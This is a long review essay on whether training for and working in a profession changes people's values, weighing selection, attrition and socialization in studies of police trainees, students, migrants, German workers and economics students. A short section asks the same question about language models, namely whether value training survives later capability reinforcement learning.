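# Does learning a profession change a person's values? Evidence from law, finance, the military and sales, and what it implies for training AI

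## The question and how a change in values is measured

Occupational socialization is a lasting change in a person's values, beliefs or habits that comes from training for an occupation or working in it. Scholars have written about it since at least the 1950s, mostly in law, medicine, business, the police and the army. More recently, people have asked whether something similar happens in artificial intelligence, because developers train a language model toward a set of values and then train it further for skill.

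Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, treat values as general beliefs about what is worth pursuing, which a person ranks by importance and which guide choices in many settings. They distinguish values from personality traits, which describe how someone habitually acts and feels, and from attitudes, most of which are about something narrower. A law student who comes to favour plea bargaining has changed an attitude but may care about fairness as much as before, and a change in that value would be harder to detect.

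### Four explanations for one difference

Suppose a survey shows that investment bankers care more about money than schoolteachers do. Training may have had nothing to do with the difference. People who already cared about money may have applied to banks in larger numbers, and the banks may have preferred them at interview. Both are forms of selection. Or the banks may have hired a mixed group, and the recruits who cared least about money left within a few years. This is attrition, and it leaves staff with similar values even though none of them has changed. Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, describe selection and attrition together as a kind of gravitation, in which people drift toward work that suits them and away from work that doesn't.

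The other two explanations do involve a change in the banker. If the change is lasting socialization, the banker keeps the new priorities at home and in the next job. If it is situational adjustment, the banker does what the job requires during working hours and is otherwise unchanged. To tell these apart, a researcher has to study the banker outside the role or after the banker has left it, because a questionnaire given out at the office can't distinguish them.

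Researchers define "socialization" differently, which can make their results look more opposed than they are. Bardi and colleagues use it only for acquiring the values that a new setting treats as appropriate, so a police officer who merely became more anxious about burglary would not count. Ibarra (1999), in *Provisional selves*, uses it for what an organization does to mould its members, and uses "adaptation" for what people do to fit themselves to a new role. Rossetti and colleagues define it most broadly, as any change in a person that happens "in and because of the work situation".

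Several of the explanations can hold at once. According to what personality researchers call the "corresponsive principle", the traits that draw people to a line of work are the ones that the work then strengthens. If that is right, selection and socialization push in the same direction, and observing people already established in a profession reveals only the combined effect. Lasting change may also be small. Bardi and colleagues point out that a police officer who values independence can pursue it through hobbies, or by finding a part of the job that allows it, such as designing courses for recruits. They expect values to change mainly when many parts of a person's life change together.

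### Six things that arrive together

Even proof that professional training has a lasting effect on values would not show which part of the training caused it, because students are exposed to several influences at once. Law students, for example, learn skills such as drafting a contract and finding the hole in an argument. They are also taught the field's ideas, such as the claim that a fair result emerges when two advocates each fight for one side. They start to care about the approval of peers and superiors. They face incentives of pay and promotion, with some firms offering several times what a legal aid office can. They begin to see themselves as lawyers. And they repeatedly practice certain conduct, such as arguing with conviction for whichever side the instructor assigns.

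People who learn a profession acquire skill along with new ideas, colleagues, incentives and a professional identity. Only the skill is competence in the strict sense. Someone who says that becoming good at law hardens people usually means the combined effect of all these things, and most studies of professions observe the combined effect too. A few situations partly separate them. An economics course teaches ideas to students who have no job yet and whose friends mostly study something else. A firm that switches its existing sales staff from salary to commission changes their pay and little else. An experimenter who reminds people of their profession just before a test makes them think of their professional identity without adding any skill.

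Practice is the hardest component to separate from skill, because people become skilled by practising. But practising a skill doesn't always involve rehearsing conduct with moral content. A student who drills cross-examination for a year rehearses making an honest witness look unreliable, while one who drills integrals rehearses nothing comparable. Rossetti and colleagues describe how such rehearsal could change a person. On their account, when someone's traits fit the work badly, the setting rewards behaviour that goes against those traits, the person repeats it because it is rewarded, and their personality gradually adjusts to match. If so, we should ask which conduct a training rewards, and how often.

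### What researchers measure

Questionnaires are the most direct way to measure values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, which Bardi and colleagues used, people rate items such as authority ("the right to lead or command") as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The survey measures ten values, including power, conformity and benevolence, with three to eight items for each. The theory behind it arranges the ten values in a circle, with those that share a motive next to each other and those that conflict on opposite sides.

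Some people rate every value highly, so researchers subtract each person's average rating before comparing people. The adjusted score measures a value's priority relative to the person's other values, not how strongly the person holds it. If the score for power rises, the score for at least one other value must fall, and a trainee who had come to care equally less about everything would show no change. Items meant to measure the same value can also fail to rise and fall together. Among police trainees, ratings of wealth and social power were slightly negatively correlated, although the survey counts both toward power, so Bardi and colleagues dropped wealth from the score.

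A deeper problem with questionnaires is that they record what people are willing to say. The blog Conversable Economist suggests that an economics course might make students readier to admit selfish motives without changing their behaviour. Trainees in a caring profession could just as easily learn to report unselfish motives because those answers sound right, again without behaving differently. People also rate themselves against those around them, so a recruit who felt very ambitious among school friends may feel average among other recruits and choose a lower rating without having changed.

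Trait inventories usually cover the "Big Five" of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Large national panels include them, which gives researchers many years of data on ordinary workers. But these traits are not measures of morality, since a conscientious person can be dishonest, and the inventories share the weaknesses of self-report. Moral judgment tests are more direct. They present a dilemma, such as whether to steal a drug for a dying spouse, and score the kind of reasons a person finds important. But giving good reasons is partly a skill, which law schools teach, so a higher score may reflect better argument rather than different values. People who reason well about moral dilemmas can also still behave badly.

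Conversable Economist calls for a measure based on people's actions, and researchers usually use money games for this. In a dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much to give to a stranger or a charity. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter increases the amount, and the second player decides how much to return. The games use real money, but usually only small amounts. Students who have learned about these games in class may also play the textbook solution, as they would in an exam.

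In a cheating task, participants toss a coin in private and are paid if they report a win. Researchers cannot tell whether a given person lied, but they can estimate how often the group lied, because honest reports would be about half wins. If 60 of every 100 reported tosses are wins, people misreported about 10 of the roughly 50 losing tosses, or one in five. The task measures behavior at one moment and in one frame of mind, so it cannot by itself show whether that behavior reflects a lasting value or an adjustment to the situation.

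Finally, career plans have the advantage of carrying real consequences, but they also depend on much besides values. A student who gives up on legal aid work may have stopped caring about poor clients, or may need a higher salary to repay loans.

### Which comparisons can show a cause

The weakest design is the snapshot, which compares members of an occupation, or final-year students, with other people at a single point in time. A snapshot cannot distinguish between the four explanations, because they all predict the same result. Even describing a snapshot correctly requires a comparison group. Bardi and colleagues note that people nearly everywhere rate benevolence highest of the ten values, so finding that nurses do too would not show that they differ from other people.

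Following the same people over time is better, since it shows whether anyone has changed. The first measurement has to come before training has had time to affect their values, and the second has to come late enough for a change to appear. Bardi and colleagues report that earlier studies found meaningful value change over gaps of at least nine months and a less clear pattern over gaps of three months. Some people also drop out, and they may differ from those who stay, so a careful researcher compares the two groups' first answers. A study that follows only trainees cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of getting older.

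A difference-in-differences design adds a group that did not train and follows it over the same period. The researcher subtracts that group's change from the trainees' change. The following example uses invented numbers on a 100-point scale of how much people care about money.

| | At entry | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee bankers | 57 | 60 | +3 |
| Comparison group | 49 | 50 | +1 |
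| Gap | 8 | 10 | +2 |

At the end of training, there is a ten-point gap between trainee bankers and people of the same age outside banking, but eight of those points were there on the first day. Trainees moved by three points and the others moved by one, so the effect of training is two points. A newspaper that looked only at the final gap might well report that banking makes people greedy.

Even those two points may be due to attrition rather than training. Suppose 100 trainees started with an average of 57, and 20 of them, who averaged 49 at entry, left before the second survey. The 80 who stayed must then have averaged 59 at entry, because 80 × 59 plus 20 × 49 makes 5,700, the total for all 100. They finished at 60, so they changed by one point, the same as the comparison group, and the effect of training is zero. Comparing the same individuals at both dates avoids this problem, but the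 table alone doesn't show whether that was done.

Sample size is also a problem. If individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 12 points, a study needs around 560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of two points. With 40 people in each group, the smallest effect it could detect that reliably is about 7.5 points. A small panel that finds no change therefore rules out only a large effect.

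Difference-in-differences also assumes that the two groups would have changed equally if neither had trained, which nobody can check directly. People who choose banking at 22 might have come to care more about money whatever job they took. Random assignment removes this problem. Researchers don't assign careers at random, but governments have drafted soldiers by lottery, and the men drawn differ from the rest only by chance. The comparison has to include everyone in the lottery, whether or not they served, because who ends up serving is not random. If being drawn raises the share who serve from 10 to 50 percent and moves the average score by one point, dividing one by 0.4 gives an effect of 2.5 points on the men who served because they were drawn, provided that being drawn affected their scores in no other way.

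A lottery still assigns skill, ideas, peers, pay, identity and practice together, and it provides little evidence about volunteers, who may respond differently from conscripts. Laboratory experiments can randomize a single component, such as the vocabulary of economics, but usually for only a few minutes, and even an hour is far less exposure than a degree provides.

### The same question about a language model

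Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as the standard place to start. Value training follows. Anthropic, for example, has published a description of the character it wants its model Claude to have, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training toward it with documents about that character, stories of AIs behaving admirably, example conversations and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In capability reinforcement learning (capability RL), the score depends on success at a task, such as a correct answer in mathematics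 or a program that passes its tests. These stages can overlap.

Capability RL can come last in training, and developers are doing more of it, so people ask whether it erodes a model's values. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in ability have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation during use. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining lasts much better. However, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards can improve reasoning without reducing safety, and *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) still lists whether alignment survives capability RL as an open question. In *Claude's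 Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) express a hope familiar from human professions, that Claude will resemble a person who has good personal values and is also extremely good at their job. They also observe that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model.

Measurement is easier with models in one respect, because a developer can copy a model and give only one copy an extra stage of training, so selection and attrition can't explain a difference between the two. Deciding what to measure is no easier than with people. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 questions on 11 contested topics to successive saved versions of a model, drew five answers to each, and had another model estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. If the average estimated probability of support rose from 0.30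 to 0.45 between two versions, the drift would be 0.15. But a stance on immigration is closer to what Bardi and colleagues call an attitude than to a value. The doubt about economics students also applies to models, because a changed answer may show only that the model has become more likely to take sides.

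## Who enters and who leaves an occupation

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider used selection and attrition together to explain why the people in an organization resemble one another, and Bardi and colleagues extend his account to other settings. Small differences in who applies, who is hired and who leaves can add up to a large difference between an occupation's members and the general population, even if nobody's values change. Suppose half of all young adults give high priority to obeying rules, and these people are twice as likely as the rest to apply to the police. They then make up two-thirds of applicants. If recruiters accept them at one and a half times the rate of the others, they make up three-quarters of recruits. If one in five of them resigns within five years, against two in five of the others, they make up 80 percent of the officers who remain.

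Evidence from many fields suggests that people with different traits and values enter different occupations. Bardi and colleagues cite research in which people's traits at 18 predicted the features of their jobs at 26. They also cite studies in which economics students valued their own success more than other students did, and less agreeable people were more likely to choose military service. These findings don't show how much people change after they enter an occupation.

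### Police recruits, students and migrants

Bardi and colleagues ran three studies that measured people's values soon after they entered a new setting and again later. In the first, 81 trainees at an English police force completed the Schwartz survey in the second week of a two-year course. They had taken an oath and received uniforms but had only sat in classrooms. Nine months later, after placements in prisons and some police duties on the street, 63 trainees completed the survey, 39 of whom had also completed the first. The researchers expected police work to suit people who value conformity and power and care less about self-direction (independent thought and action).

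The trainees fitted that description from the start. Compared with 912 Britons aged 19 to 44 in the European Social Survey, they scored 0.73 higher on conformity, 0.56 higher on power and 0.21 lower on self-direction, where one unit is the typical spread of a person's own ratings. Across the three values together, being a trainee accounted for about 7 percent of the variation, which Bardi and colleagues call a small effect. Nine months of training didn't widen these differences. Average power scores did not change, while conformity fell by 0.17 points on the survey's nine-point scale and self-direction rose by 0.10. Neither change was statistically significant, and both were the opposite of what socialization into the police would produce.

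With 39 people, though, the study could reliably detect only a change of around half a standard deviation or more. The trainees and the public also filled in different questionnaires, so some of the gap between them at entry may come from the wording. And a steady average can hide individual changes that cancel out. Trainees' early ratings of security barely predicted their later ones (a correlation of 0.12, against 0.82 for tradition). Police work protects public order but puts officers in danger, and Bardi and colleagues suggest that some trainees came to value security more and others less.

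The second study gave psychology and business students at an English university the same questionnaire at the start of their first, second and third years. The researchers expected psychology to suit people who value benevolence (care for those close to them) and universalism (care for everyone), and business to suit people who value power. They recruited roughly 300 first-year students in each subject, of whom 131 in psychology and 65 in business answered all three times. The table shows the psychology students' average minus the business students' average, in points on the nine-point scale.

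| Value | Gap at start of year 1 | Gap at start of year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| Universalism | +0.51 | +0.32 |
| Power | −1.19 | −1.09 |

The first-year gaps are substantial, at roughly 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 standard deviations. Over two years of study, one gap widened and the other two narrowed, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they changed on these values. The psychology students also came to care more about excitement and pleasure, but working in psychology does not require that change.

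To check whether the first few weeks at university had already shaped the students' values, Bardi and colleagues surveyed 107 prospective students 8 to 11 months before their courses began. All were fairly or completely sure of their subject. Prospective psychology students rated power 1.29 points lower than prospective business students did. This is the best evidence of selection in the three studies, because the difference existed before any teaching began.

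One result linked changes in values to a future occupation. Between their first and third years, psychology students who were considering management by the third year came to value power more (a standardized coefficient of 0.32), and those considering a career to make lots of money came to value benevolence less (−0.19). The researchers asked about careers only in the third year, so they can't tell whether the plans changed the values or the reverse.

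The third study followed Poles who had moved to Britain within the previous three months. Of the 418 who answered the first survey, 151 stayed in Britain and answered two more at nine-month intervals. On arrival, they gave self-direction and stimulation more priority than people in Poland did, and power, security, conformity and tradition less. Britons differ from Poles in the same direction on all six. Over the next 18 months, the migrants' values as a whole moved closer to British ones. The difference between migrants and Britons accounted for 31 percent of the variation across the ten values measured in the first survey, 26 percent in the second and 16 percent in the third.

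Bardi and colleagues take this as evidence of socialization, but only two values changed significantly when tested separately, and neither change clearly supports that reading. New arrivals scored 0.41 on self-direction, already close to the British average of 0.48, and then rose past it to 0.66. On power, Britons score lower than Poles, so adopting British values should have meant caring less about it. But the migrants arrived with a score of −1.39, below both the British average of −0.93 and the Polish one of −0.67, and rose to −1.08, which brought them closer to both averages by the same amount. Their scores would also have risen this way if they had cared less about status while settling in and regained their interest afterwards.

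Bardi and colleagues read the three studies as support for their view that values change more when more of a person's life changes. For the police trainees, mainly the working day changed. Students also had new friends and usually a new home, and migrants had a new country and language as well. The results fit this view, but three groups are too few to establish it, especially since they also differed in the values at stake, the length of the study and the number of people. The police study, which found the least change, was the shortest and the smallest. An earlier study by Bardi and other colleagues supports the view better, because it found within a single sample that the values of people who went through more life changes also changed more. But it counted change in any direction, so it does not show that people moved toward what their new setting favoured.

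All three groups had also chosen their new setting. People who already fit a setting have little to adjust, but someone pushed into an unfamiliar role may have to adjust much more. Bardi and colleagues leave the study of people who did not choose their role to future research.

### Personality over twelve and fifteen years

Large national panels can detect changes that a study of 39 trainees would miss. Rossetti and colleagues used a panel that surveys a representative sample of Germans every year and included 15 personality questions in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. For every pair of workers, they added up the differences between the two people's answers to get a personality distance from 0 to 90. They also scored the distance between the pair's occupations, from 0 for the same occupation to 4 for unrelated ones. For example, a doctor is 2 away from a pharmacologist and 4 away from a gardener.

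They then tested joining, leaving and staying separately and found a tiny effect of each. The average pair of people is 23 points apart in personality. Among 5,332 people who entered an occupation between 2005 and 2009, those with similar personalities tended to enter similar occupations, but ten extra points of personality distance went with only 0.015 extra points of occupational distance. People who later left an occupation began an average of 22.90 points away from colleagues who stayed, while the stayers were 22.85 points from one another. That difference of 0.05 points grew to 0.35 in the 2013 to 2017 period, the largest found. As for socialization, two people who stayed in the same occupation from 2005 to 2009 ended up about 0.45 points closer than two who stayed in unrelated ones, after the researchers allowed for how far apart they had started.

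Rossetti and colleagues say it remains unclear which of these processes contributes most. They think their estimate of socialization may be too low, because some people who fit badly reshape the job rather than themselves. But it may also be too high because of how the calculation adjusts for starting distance. Answers to a short questionnaire are noisy, and people shift for many reasons, so an extra point of distance in 2005 predicted only 0.37 extra points in 2009. Pairs in the same occupation were about 0.6 points closer than the average pair in 2005. Suppose nobody had converged and these pairs were still 0.6 points closer in 2009. The calculation would attribute only 0.22 points (0.37 × 0.6) to the starting difference and the other 0.38 to the shared occupation. Most of the reported effect could therefore be a lasting effect of selection.

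Agreeableness is probably the Big Five trait closest to how people treat one another, and the German results for it support attrition more than change on the job. In every period, leavers differed more from stayers in agreeableness than stayers differed from each other, and people who stayed in similar occupations did not become more alike in it.

A smaller study, Wille and De Fruyt's *Vocations as a Source of Identity*, found the opposite for some jobs. It followed 266 college graduates who had completed a 240-item personality inventory three months before graduating in 1994. The graduates described their jobs a year later, repeated the inventory in 2009 and described their jobs again in 2010. The researchers scored each job on six types of work. "Enterprising" work, for example, means persuading or managing others, and "conventional" work means keeping records and handling data in an orderly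 way.

Personality again predicted which jobs graduates entered. More extraverted graduates went into more enterprising jobs (a correlation of 0.39), and more open ones into more artistic jobs (0.30). Of 30 pairings of a trait with a type of work, nine showed a significant link at entry, ranging from 0.14 to 0.39. The first job also predicted later personality change in eight of the 30 pairings, with effects from 0.14 to 0.22, whereas chance would produce one or two. The strongest selection effect was nearly twice as large as the strongest job effect, but the job effects were far from negligible.

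Only one of the eight effects fit the corresponsive principle, which Wille and De Fruyt had used to predict that a job would strengthen the traits that led someone to it. Extraversion had the strongest link to enterprising work at entry, but it did not change in response to that work. Agreeableness rose over the 15 years in the group as a whole, but it rose less among graduates whose first jobs were more enterprising (−0.21) or more conventional (−0.22). Yet less agreeable graduates had not been significantly more likely to enter either kind of job.

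This is the clearest sign in these studies that business-like work changes how people deal with others, but it calls for some caution. Most graduates' jobs became more enterprising over the 15 years, but less so for graduates who were more agreeable at the start, so influence ran in both directions. The graduates also described their own jobs, and their scores for enterprising work agreed only weakly with independent codings of their job titles (0.28 at the first measurement). A more combative person may describe the same job in more combative terms. And a manager who has learned to refuse requests and bargain hard will score lower on agreeableness but may be just as honest as before.

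*School or Work?* compared young people who entered vocational training with young people who went to an academic school, matching the two groups on their earlier characteristics. Six years later, the vocational group was more conscientious and less interested in investigative, social and enterprising activities. The matching makes selection a less likely explanation for these differences, but it can't rule out earlier differences that nobody measured. This study, too, measured traits and interests rather than moral values.

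### The sociologists' case that work changes people

Sociologists had argued decades earlier that work does change people, mainly through what a job allows them to do. In *Occupational Experience and Psychological Functioning* (1973), Kohn and Schooler reported that a set of twelve job conditions was related to how men thought and felt both on and off the job. This is evidence against pure situational adjustment, but it doesn't rule out selection, since independent-minded men may end up in freer jobs.

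In *Job Conditions and Personality*, Kohn and Schooler (1982) used longitudinal data to try to separate the effect of jobs on personality from the effect of personality on the jobs people hold. They concluded that self-directed work, which is complex, varied and loosely supervised, made men more flexible thinkers and more self-directed in their outlook, while oppressive conditions caused distress. They also found that flexible, self-directed men moved over time into more responsible jobs that gave them more freedom.

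Schooler, Mulatu and Oates (2004), in *Occupational Self-Direction, Intellectual Functioning, and Self-Directed Orientation in Older Workers*, explain the method, which they carried over from the earlier research. In simplified form, it consists of two equations, one for a person's outlook at the second interview and one for the job held then:

later outlook = a × earlier outlook + b × later job + other causes

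later job = c × earlier job + d × later outlook + other causes

Here b is socialization, the effect of job on outlook, and d is selection, the effect of outlook on job. Either could produce a correlation between later job and later outlook, so the correlation alone can't separate them. The researchers therefore assume that the earlier job affects later outlook only through the later job, and that earlier outlook affects the later job only through later outlook. Suppose that, among people who began with the same outlook, those whose earlier job was one point freer now have jobs 0.5 points freer and an outlook 0.1 points more self-directed. Under the first assumption, the whole 0.1-point difference in outlook comes from the 0.5-point difference in current jobs, so b is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2.

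That assumption is strong, because a job someone held years ago may have had its own lasting effect. Schooler and colleagues accept this and read b as the combined effect of the past and present job, which still counts as socialization. Unmeasured causes are a more serious problem. If a confident upbringing helped someone get a freer job early on and also kept making that person more independent, the method would attribute the effect of the upbringing to the job.

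With this method, Schooler and colleagues found that the effect of self-directed work persisted late in life. Their sample came from a study of 3,101 employed American men interviewed in 1964, 687 of whom were interviewed again in 1974, along with many of their wives. By 1994–95, the researchers could use only the 244 men and women who had been employed in 1974, were still working and gave an interview.

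In *Work Experience and Occupational Value Socialization*, Mortimer and Lorence (1979) followed male college graduates for ten years and found that autonomy and income at work influenced their work values, meaning what they wanted from a job, such as interesting work, contact with people or good pay. Rewarding experiences strengthened the same values that had guided the men's choice of work. Wille and De Fruyt later looked for this pattern in personality and mostly did not find it. Lindsay and Knox (1984) found influence in both directions for education as well, using a national sample of 9,208 high school seniors surveyed in 1972 and again in 1979. The students' work values affected how much education they got, and their education then affected those values.

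Growing up explains some of this change. Johnson (2002), in *Social Origins, Adolescent Experiences, and Work Value Trajectories*, found that young people's work values change substantially as they enter adulthood, generally toward more realism, and that the path differs with family background, gender and race. An effect of ageing that was the same for everyone could not explain why men with more autonomy changed differently from men with less, but one that varies with background could, if background also affects who gets the autonomy.

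Work values are also narrower than the values in the Schwartz survey. A man who comes to care more about his salary after years of good pay has not necessarily become less fair or less kind. The closest the older research comes to measuring morality is a four-item scale, part of its measure of outlook, that Schooler and colleagues call "personally responsible morality". People at one end hold themselves to their own moral standards, and people at the other equate morality with obeying the letter of the law and keeping out of trouble. The scale measures whose standards a person follows, not what those standards are. On this account, close supervision and routine would push both a lawyer and a machine operator toward conformity, whatever their occupations teach about right and wrong.

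## Learning a field's ideas in economics and business

Kohn and Schooler explained changes in workers mainly by how much freedom their jobs gave them, not by what their occupations taught. Researchers who want to know whether ideas alone can change people have often studied economics students. Undergraduate economics models usually assume that everyone acts like *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who calculates which choice benefits them most and does not care what happens to others. Many economists know that real people aren't like this, but students may spend years predicting what such a person would do, and critics have long suspected that this makes students more selfish.

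Learning economists' model of self-interested behaviour could make students more selfish in several ways. Girardi (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative*, suggests that the model could become a norm, because people tend to copy behaviour they see often and believe to be common. Buchter similarly argues that microeconomics textbooks promote a social norm of self-interest, which then makes the theory's predictions come true. The model could also change what students expect of others. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996), in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens*, argue that economics encourages people to see others as self-interested, and that people who expect a partner to cheat them nearly always cheat too. The model could also give students an excuse, since they may feel better about keeping money for themselves if they have learned that everybody would. Girardi adds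 that a course could have the opposite effect by teaching students how much trade between strangers depends on honesty.

The prisoner's dilemma, a game that many of these studies use, shows how changed expectations differ from changed preferences. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing each other's choice. In one version, each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays a dollar more, whatever the other player does. Now suppose that defecting on a cooperator would make a student feel bad enough to cancel $2 of her winnings. Defecting is then worth $1 to her in either case, while cooperating is worth $2 times the probability that her partner cooperates. She will cooperate if she thinks that probability is above one half. A course that lowers her estimate from 60 to 40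 percent will make her defect, even though she dislikes betraying a cooperator as much as before.

### The case that economics reduces cooperation

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students play this game for real money. The students met in groups of three, talked, and then chose in private how to play against each of the other two. In 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4 percent of the time and other students 38.8 percent. Men defected more than women, and economics majors are more often men. After allowing for sex, year of study and the version of the game, a gap of about 17 percentage points remained.

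In one version, players could promise each other to cooperate, although nobody could enforce the promise. The gap then almost disappeared, with defection rates of 28.6 percent for economics majors and 25.9 percent for the others. A purely self-interested player would have broken the promise, so either most economics majors felt bound by their word, or the promises made them more confident in their partners.

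Frank and colleagues compared students early and late in their degrees to find out whether training had caused the gap. The table shows how often the students defected when they could not make promises.

| | First two years | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 20.0 | 29.8 |

Older students in other subjects were more cooperative than younger ones, but among economics majors there was almost no such difference. Two-thirds of the final gap between economics majors and other students was already there in the first half of the degree, though some of those students had already taken economics courses. The younger and older students were different people, so the wider gap later on could reflect who stayed in the major.

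In another test, Frank and colleagues did follow the same students over a semester. At the start and end, they asked whether a business owner would report a billing error in the owner's favour, and whether a stranger would return a lost envelope containing $100. They also asked what the students would do themselves. More students moved toward dishonest answers in an introductory economics class whose instructor stressed the prisoner's dilemma than in one whose instructor did not, and the fewest did so in an astronomy class. This is consistent with an effect of teaching, but the choices were hypothetical, and half of the questions measured what students expected of others rather than their own honesty.

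Frank and colleagues say the evidence that a difference exists is more compelling than the evidence that training causes it. They also recruited many players from courses that cover the prisoner's dilemma, so some may have treated the game as an exam question.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In the researchers' survey of American professors, 9.3 percent of economists reported giving nothing to charity, against 1.1 to 4.2 percent in other groups of disciplines, but that was only seven of 75 economists. Economists as a group gave 91 percent of what their estimated incomes would predict and volunteered slightly more hours than average. In reply, Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation*, urged researchers to study real-world behavior rather than behavior in experimental games. They left envelopes containing money in classrooms. Ifcher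 and Zarghamee report that envelopes left in economics classes were more likely to be mailed than those left in other classes, though nobody knows who picked them up.

### Donations at the University of Zurich

Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated*, studied real donations across a whole university. Every semester, on the form that renewed their registration, University of Zurich students could tick one box to give 7 francs (about $4.20) to a fund for cheap student loans and another to give 5 francs (about $3) to a fund for foreign students. The data covered 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters from 1998 to 2001. New students made their first decision before attending any lectures.

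| Share giving to at least one fund | Economics and business | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| First decision, before any lecture | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| Basic stage (about two years) | 67.2% | 71.1% |
| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% |
| Doctoral stage | 61.3% | 60.6% |

The gap of nearly five points in the first row cannot come from university teaching. Its growth to 14 points in the main stage may reflect selection rather than training, because students enter that stage only after passing an exam and then choose between economics proper and business. In the main stage, 66 percent of economics students gave, against 54 percent of business students. Frey and Meier also had data on some of these students from before they chose. Among them, 73 percent of future economics students had given, against 61 percent of future business students, so the 12-point difference existed before they specialized.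 This agrees with Bardi and colleagues' finding that future business students valued power more before their courses began.

Both groups seem to have given about seven points less after specializing, while students in other subjects gave only one point less. But the data span only five semesters, so the averages before and after cover partly different people. Frey and Meier therefore compared each student's decisions with the same student's earlier ones. They found that additional semesters of economics had no significant effect, and concluded that selection explains the difference.

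Frey and Meier's comparison is less decisive than the size of the data set suggests, because it uses only the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once. For a student who was equally likely to give or not, the margin of error means that six extra semesters of economics could have done anything from lowering the chance of giving by about 12 percentage points to raising it by about 5. Students who had attended a high school with an economic orientation were also 3.9 points less likely to give, and Frey and Meier can't tell whether the schools had changed them or had attracted less generous pupils. New economics students still gave less when the researchers left this group out.

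Comparisons with other subjects also count against blaming the theory of self-interest. Law students gave about as rarely as economics students. Veterinary students, who aren't taught *Homo economicus*, became 8.0 points less likely to give relative to arts students when they entered the main stage, compared with 7.5 points for business students.

Bauman and Rose's later study of donations, described by Conversable Economist, also found no effect of economics courses on economics majors, but students in other majors gave less after taking them. People who chose economics may already have been close to its picture of human nature, leaving them less room to change. If so, studies that follow only majors could understate how much the ideas can affect people who did not seek them out.

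### One semester in Massachusetts

In *Does economics make you selfish*, Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2021) tested preferences and expectations separately. They surveyed students in four intermediate microeconomics courses and one large nutrition course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst at the start and end of a semester. Of 295 enrolled students, 207 took part. The participants played a trust game and divided money between themselves and charities, and they could earn more by correctly guessing what other players had done. They also answered questions about markets, regulation and immigration.

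The study used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes among the economics students with changes among the nutrition students. At the start, the economics students were much more favourable to markets and slightly less generous, although the difference in generosity was uncertain. Over the semester, the two groups changed by similar amounts in generosity, in reciprocity (returning money to someone who had trusted them) and in what they expected of others. Some of the economics courses taught the conventional curriculum and others a "post-Walrasian" alternative, but the content made no discernible difference.

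The one notable change was in views on immigration. Economics students became less opposed to the statement that a country should admit only immigrants who would improve current residents' lives. In an earlier version of the study, presented by Girardi and colleagues and based on 202 students, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations (standard error 0.13). It was only marginally significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested, and most economics students still disagreed with the statement.

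With that standard error, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.36 standard deviations (2.8 times the standard error). If the estimates for generosity were about as precise, the study would probably have missed a drop in generosity of a tenth of a standard deviation from one course, and several courses in a row with that effect could add up to a large change. Most students also take an introductory course before an intermediate one, so some of the difference at the start may come from earlier teaching rather than selection.

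Laboratory experiments with much shorter lessons do find effects. In *The Rapid Evolution of Homo Economicus* (2016), Ifcher and Zarghamee found that people randomly assigned to brief economics lessons then played money games more selfishly. The lessons included the claims that everyone is self-interested and tries to maximize their payments. In an experiment by Molinsky and colleagues, business leaders unscrambled phrases before giving a subordinate bad news. Those whose phrases came from economics, such as "analyse costs and benefits", felt less empathy and showed less compassion. Random assignment rules out selection in both experiments. But someone who has just read that everyone maximizes payments may take it as a hint about how to play, and Girardi and colleagues suggest that such effects may not last.

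### Caring less about others or expecting less of them

Frank and colleagues tried to separate preferences from expectations by asking students what they would do if they were certain their partner would cooperate. Among 31 students in an advanced economics course, 58 percent said they would defect, compared with 34 percent of students outside economics. Since the question gave everyone the same expectation, the economics students must have differed in something else as well, or at least in what they were willing to admit. Gerlach (2017) found that expectations explain part of the difference between economics students and others.

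Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2022, *Economics students*) looked at when each difference appears. In 2010 they surveyed 600 students at the University of Granada, grouping business students with economics students. One question measured compassion by asking whether students worried less about their own money than about people who had less. Another asked whether higher unemployment benefits would make fewer people willing to work. The percentages below are the shares of students who chose 4 or more on a seven-point agreement scale.

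| | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion: economics and business | 39% | 43% |
| Compassion: other subjects | 51% | 56% |
| Benefits discourage work: economics and business | 78% | 87% |
| Benefits discourage work: other subjects | 74% | 65% |

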